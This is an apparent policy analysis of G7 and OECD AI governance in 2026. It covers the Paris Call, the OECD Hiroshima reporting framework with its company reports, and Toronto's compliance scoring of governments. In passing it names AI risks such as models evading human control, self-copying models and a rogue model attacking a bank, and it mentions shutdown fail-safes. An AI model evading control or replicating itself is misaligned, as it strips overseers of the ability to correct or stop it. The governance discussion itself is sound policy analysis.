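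G7 finance ministers and central bank governors followed up at a meeting in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had not announced a date. If the exercises take place, they will be a more tangible result than anything in the Evian text.

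### The chair's statement of 20 October

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with G7 counterparts about creating an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. The fullest account is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

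France went further on the dangers than the ministers had in May. The statement covers misuse for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological and radiological purposes, as well as unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement also describes a need for G7 members to coordinate in identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them.

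The statement contains no decision to set up such an arrangement. Members considered several ways to improve coordination, including a dedicated high-level group that could act across the G7's separate tracks when something serious happened quickly. Such a group would be useful because a rogue model that attacked a bank might concern all four of the existing channels listed in a footnote, which answer to digital ministries, cyber security agencies, finance ministries and foreign ministries. For the technical work, the statement points to existing bodies, including the evaluation network, international standards organisations and the OECD. Solomon's proposed organisation is not on 春夏冬's list of these bodies.

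The United States attended, but France issued the text as chair. The text records a discussion, so it commits no government to anything.

### The Paris Call

Three weeks later, some of the same governments signed a much firmer document outside the G7. The Élysée published it on 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and list of signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed. Three G7 countries, the United States, Germany and Italy, did not sign, and neither did the EU.

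Nine companies also signed this text, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google. Some developers have therefore made its developer commitments themselves. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies together agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

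The governments' clearest promise is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A year from now, anyone could check whether each of the nine governments has set one up. The wording on incidents is softer, as the signatories only "recognize the value of" stronger reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The Call sets no deadlines and appoints nobody to monitor the signatories.

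### Whether it matters that the G7 regulates nobody

The G7 has no power to fine a company or stop a release, so a developer can ignore all 11 actions in the Code without penalty from the G7. A sceptic could therefore say that the Code's exact wording doesn't matter. The Code also has no equivalent to the duty CAIDP wants to terminate AI systems that evade human control.

But a standard can be useful without a penalty if it is specific enough to show when someone falls short of it. If a company that has endorsed the Code releases a major new model and publishes nothing about its red-teaming, a journalist or legislator can point to action 3, and the company cannot credibly claim that it didn't know what was expected. The same goes for a developer that never considered whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps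 for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the wider framework as a promising sign of international alignment on responsible AI development. A company that works in several G7 countries gains something from having one list.

The qualifying phrases weaken this defence, since a company can always argue that a test was not "appropriate" in its case. The defence also applies only to companies, so a critic could not use the 11 actions to show that Italy or the United States had neglected the risks of advanced AI. She could cite only the governments' promise to develop proposals, which they kept, and their promise to initiate discussions, which expires on 31 December.

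## Who checks: company reports to the OECD and outside scoring of governments

The OECD's Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that grew out of the G7's Code, covers companies and other organisations that build or use AI, but not governments. Volunteer researchers at the University of Toronto check on governments, without an official mandate.

### How the questionnaire works

The framework began as a tool for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the current rules in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, companies that only use or supply such systems may also take part. Each must be based in an eligible jurisdiction. Those that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire get their names and logos on an OECD web page under the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand.

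The first version of the reporting framework had seven sections and 39 questions, according to 総務省's *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's communications ministry. The sections broadly follow the Code's 11 actions, from finding risks to labelling AI content. One question was yes-or-no, and organisations could answer the others at whatever length they liked.

None of the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mentions biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-copying models, all of which the Code lists as dangers. The questions refer to "unreasonable risks" and "systemic risks", so a developer could complete the form without saying whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. The security questions are more specific, covering how a company limits access to unreleased model weights,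 how often it reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

An organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They may privately ask for more information, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes each report in full, with a disclaimer that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the Code.

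The rules require a new report at least every 12 months, although the OECD's announcements only "invite" or "encourage" annual updates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published reports in April 2025 but did not publish their next ones until October 2026, more than 17 months later. The OECD was revising the questionnaire in the meantime, which may explain the delay.

The only penalty is removal from the brand page. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its annual report or ignores a request for more information. It may also remove one if "it is found" that the organisation acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly gave false information. The rules don't specify who would make that finding. Since the OECD's staff do not verify answers, a journalist or a former employee would probably have to bring them the evidence.

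### What a reader can verify

One question in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" The question matters because the Code has no rule for a failed test. OpenAI replied that evaluations before release help it design controls, adjust a model and decide whether to deploy it. It added that red-teaming often leads to retraining or new safeguards, and that staff document the results and set priorities for action.

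All of this may be true, but readers can't confirm it from the answer. OpenAI didn't name any model it had delayed or changed because of a test, or any result that would require it to do so. Its answer to an earlier question was firmer. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a risk category needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. Anyone can look up that rule, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI has rated a particular model correctly.

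Other claims are easier to check. OpenAI said that more than 100 external red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested its GPT-4o model before launch. It linked to the model's system card, a technical document issued with a release. OpenAI also produced the card, so a match would show only that the company had been consistent. Its references to METR and Apollo, two independent organisations that tested its o1 model, are better evidence because both know what they tested and could publicly contradict a false account.

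Anthropic filed on the same day and mostly referred readers elsewhere. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question about acting on test results with a single sentence pointing to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, its website on safety practices. The hub may well have the details, so Anthropic did not necessarily disclose less overall. But Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so the report on the OECD's site does not preserve what the company was claiming in April 2025. The two developers are also hard to compare from their reports, because the other one wrote a few paragraphs where Anthropic gave a link.

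### Who has reported

The 20 organisations that tested a draft in 2024 included research institutions and firms that audit AI as well as developers, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). MLex reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic agreed before the launch to file by 15 April 2025. All four had reports among the 19 that the OECD published that month in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

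One more organisation filed in May 2025, in time for the OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* The abstract gives the number of reports analysed as 20, but the OECD's website now gives it as 25. Five more organisations filed between October and December, bringing the total for the first version to 25.

Interest grew with version 2.0, at least as measured by pledges. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use it when it launched in May 2026. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, but only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged were among those 35. The OECD had encouraged them to file by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but it accepts reports at any time, so the others may still report.

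The host country seems to affect participation a good deal. No French organisation reported under the first version, but nine of the 31 in October 2026 were French, after a launch in Paris during France's presidency. Japan had seven, the same number as in April 2025, as 春夏冬 noted. Participants now include organisations that are unlikely to train a frontier model, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

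Among the developers that train large models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have filed under version 2.0, and Google appears to have done so too. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges in May. Amazon was on the list, but its only report dates from October 2025. Mistral AI pledged and signed the Paris Call in November, but has not yet reported. Meta and xAI did not pledge and have filed nothing under either version. No Chinese developer has filed a report.

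A voluntary reporting scheme provides the least information about companies that don't take part. Outsiders can fill part of that gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose, whether or not they have reported to the OECD. It gave IBM 95 and xAI 14, the joint lowest score.

### What the first round found

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes varied practices. Organisations combined measurements with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms focused more on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Only a few organisations were exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

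Firms that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond testing watermarks and similar tools.

The OECD also found that investment in safety research was growing. The evidence for this is weak, because a single round of reports can show a trend only if the companies describe one, and nobody checked their descriptions. The findings are best read as a survey of what organisations were willing to say about their practices.

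Two outside assessments link weaknesses in the reports to their loose structure. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured questionnaire. In a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that preparing the reports was useful to companies, both internally and externally, and that the framework's flexibility had attracted a diverse group of participants. But that flexibility also made the reports harder to compare and left it unclear what they were for, who should read them and what readers should do with them.

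### What version 2.0 changed

The second version keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions, and it combines multiple-choice and written answers. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them. The OECD (2026) says the new version also accounts for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

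Participants had asked for more structure, and fixed answers should make reports easier to compare. But the revision was mainly meant to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones. The OECD said it extended the framework "beyond large model developers", and its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices would contribute to AI adoption. The G7's texts had shifted towards AI adoption in 2025.

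None of the changes the OECD announced concerns weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, though questions about agentic AI could touch on loss of control. Separating organisations by role would allow the OECD to ask the few companies that train frontier models harder questions without burdening organisations such as schools. It is unclear from the OECD's announcements whether it has asked those companies harder questions.

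### Whether public answers create pressure

Supporters argue that the framework is useful even without an audit, because companies answer the same questions in public and others can use the answers. MLex quoted a speaker named Hooker around the time of the launch. Hooker doubted how far anyone could act on voluntary commitments in the long term but saw value in standardising some of the questions. The OECD says the reports give companies examples to learn from and give policymakers a benchmark. Some participants told the OECD that preparing a report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

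However, pressure only works if someone compares the answers and says whose are worse. According to the OECD, participants "strongly object" to ranking because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could easily rank below one that hides it if nobody verifies their answers. But this is at least as much a reason to verify the answers as it is a reason not to rank them.

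*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some support for reporting. Companies that prepare their own transparency reports scored above its average, as did signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This may be because open companies are more willing to do all of these things. The index also found that companies tend to disclose their risk evaluations but involve outsiders too little and give too little detail for others to reproduce them. The OECD's checks do not address outside involvement or reproducibility.

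Supporters also hope that the reports will inform later rules. So far, rules seem mostly to have influenced the reports. Hersey found that companies cited EU legislation as a source for their approach to governance, and the OECD says that some organisations reported to prepare for regulation. That could still change. According to 春夏冬, the G7 chair's statement of 20 October 2026 lists the Reporting Framework among existing work that members could use in dealing with frontier models.

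### How Toronto scores governments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects some of the commitments from each summit and looks for public evidence that members have acted on them. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), its latest full assessment, covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada. Members receive +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers convert the average into a percentage, with −1 as 0 per cent and +1 as 100, so a government that has only started work on a commitment gets 50 per cent.

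The average for the 20 commitments was 80 per cent. Two of them were about AI:

| Commitment | Average score | Members with only partial compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

Neither concerns the risks of advanced AI, nor do any of the other 18. Scott, in *G7 France*, a background book for the Evian summit, counts 70 technology commitments in 2025, of which just over 67 per cent were on AI. The researchers scored only two of those roughly 47 AI commitments. *G7 France* also gives average scores of 97 per cent for the assessed digital commitments of 2023 and 94 per cent for those of 2024.

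The G20 Research Group, also at Toronto, does similar work on the G20. When it assessed the leaders' promise in Rome to advance the AI Principles, which had no deadline attached, it had to decide for itself what counted as advancing them. A high score on such a promise shows that members did something consistent with the Principles, and most countries with an AI strategy could probably do that.

### Why a high score may show little

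Two Kananaskis commitments outside AI show how scores depend on what was promised. The leaders said they would "continue to work with" partner countries to develop quality infrastructure, and all eight members, including the EU, scored full marks. They also promised a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with criteria for a minimum standard. That commitment required an identifiable document, and no member complied fully. Its average was 31 per cent, the lowest of the 20. The infrastructure promise was much easier to keep, so the scores don't show that the G7 was better at infrastructure than at minerals.

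Vague promises do not always score well, though. A commitment to support countries facing debt problems was hardly more precise than the one on infrastructure, but it averaged only 56 per cent. Neither score measures how much the promise itself was worth.

The AI commitment on small firms has the same problem. It commits governments to "sustain" investment but sets no amount, so a government could comply by continuing programmes it had already planned. The researchers count what members did after the summit, which cannot show that they acted because of it.

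The Toronto researchers' method still has an advantage over the OECD's because they publish a score for each government and name those that fall short, while the OECD does not do this for companies. The researchers' work is voluntary, however, and a poor score has no official consequence.

The Evian commitments will be a harder test of the method's usefulness. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that the summit made proportionally fewer digital commitments but more than made up for this in substance. A compliance score could not confirm this, because it takes the wording of each promise as given. The request that the G7's cyber expert group improve information sharing "as appropriate" could well score highly, since a few extra meetings might be enough. If scoring follows its usual timetable, final scores will appear shortly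 before the 2027 summit.
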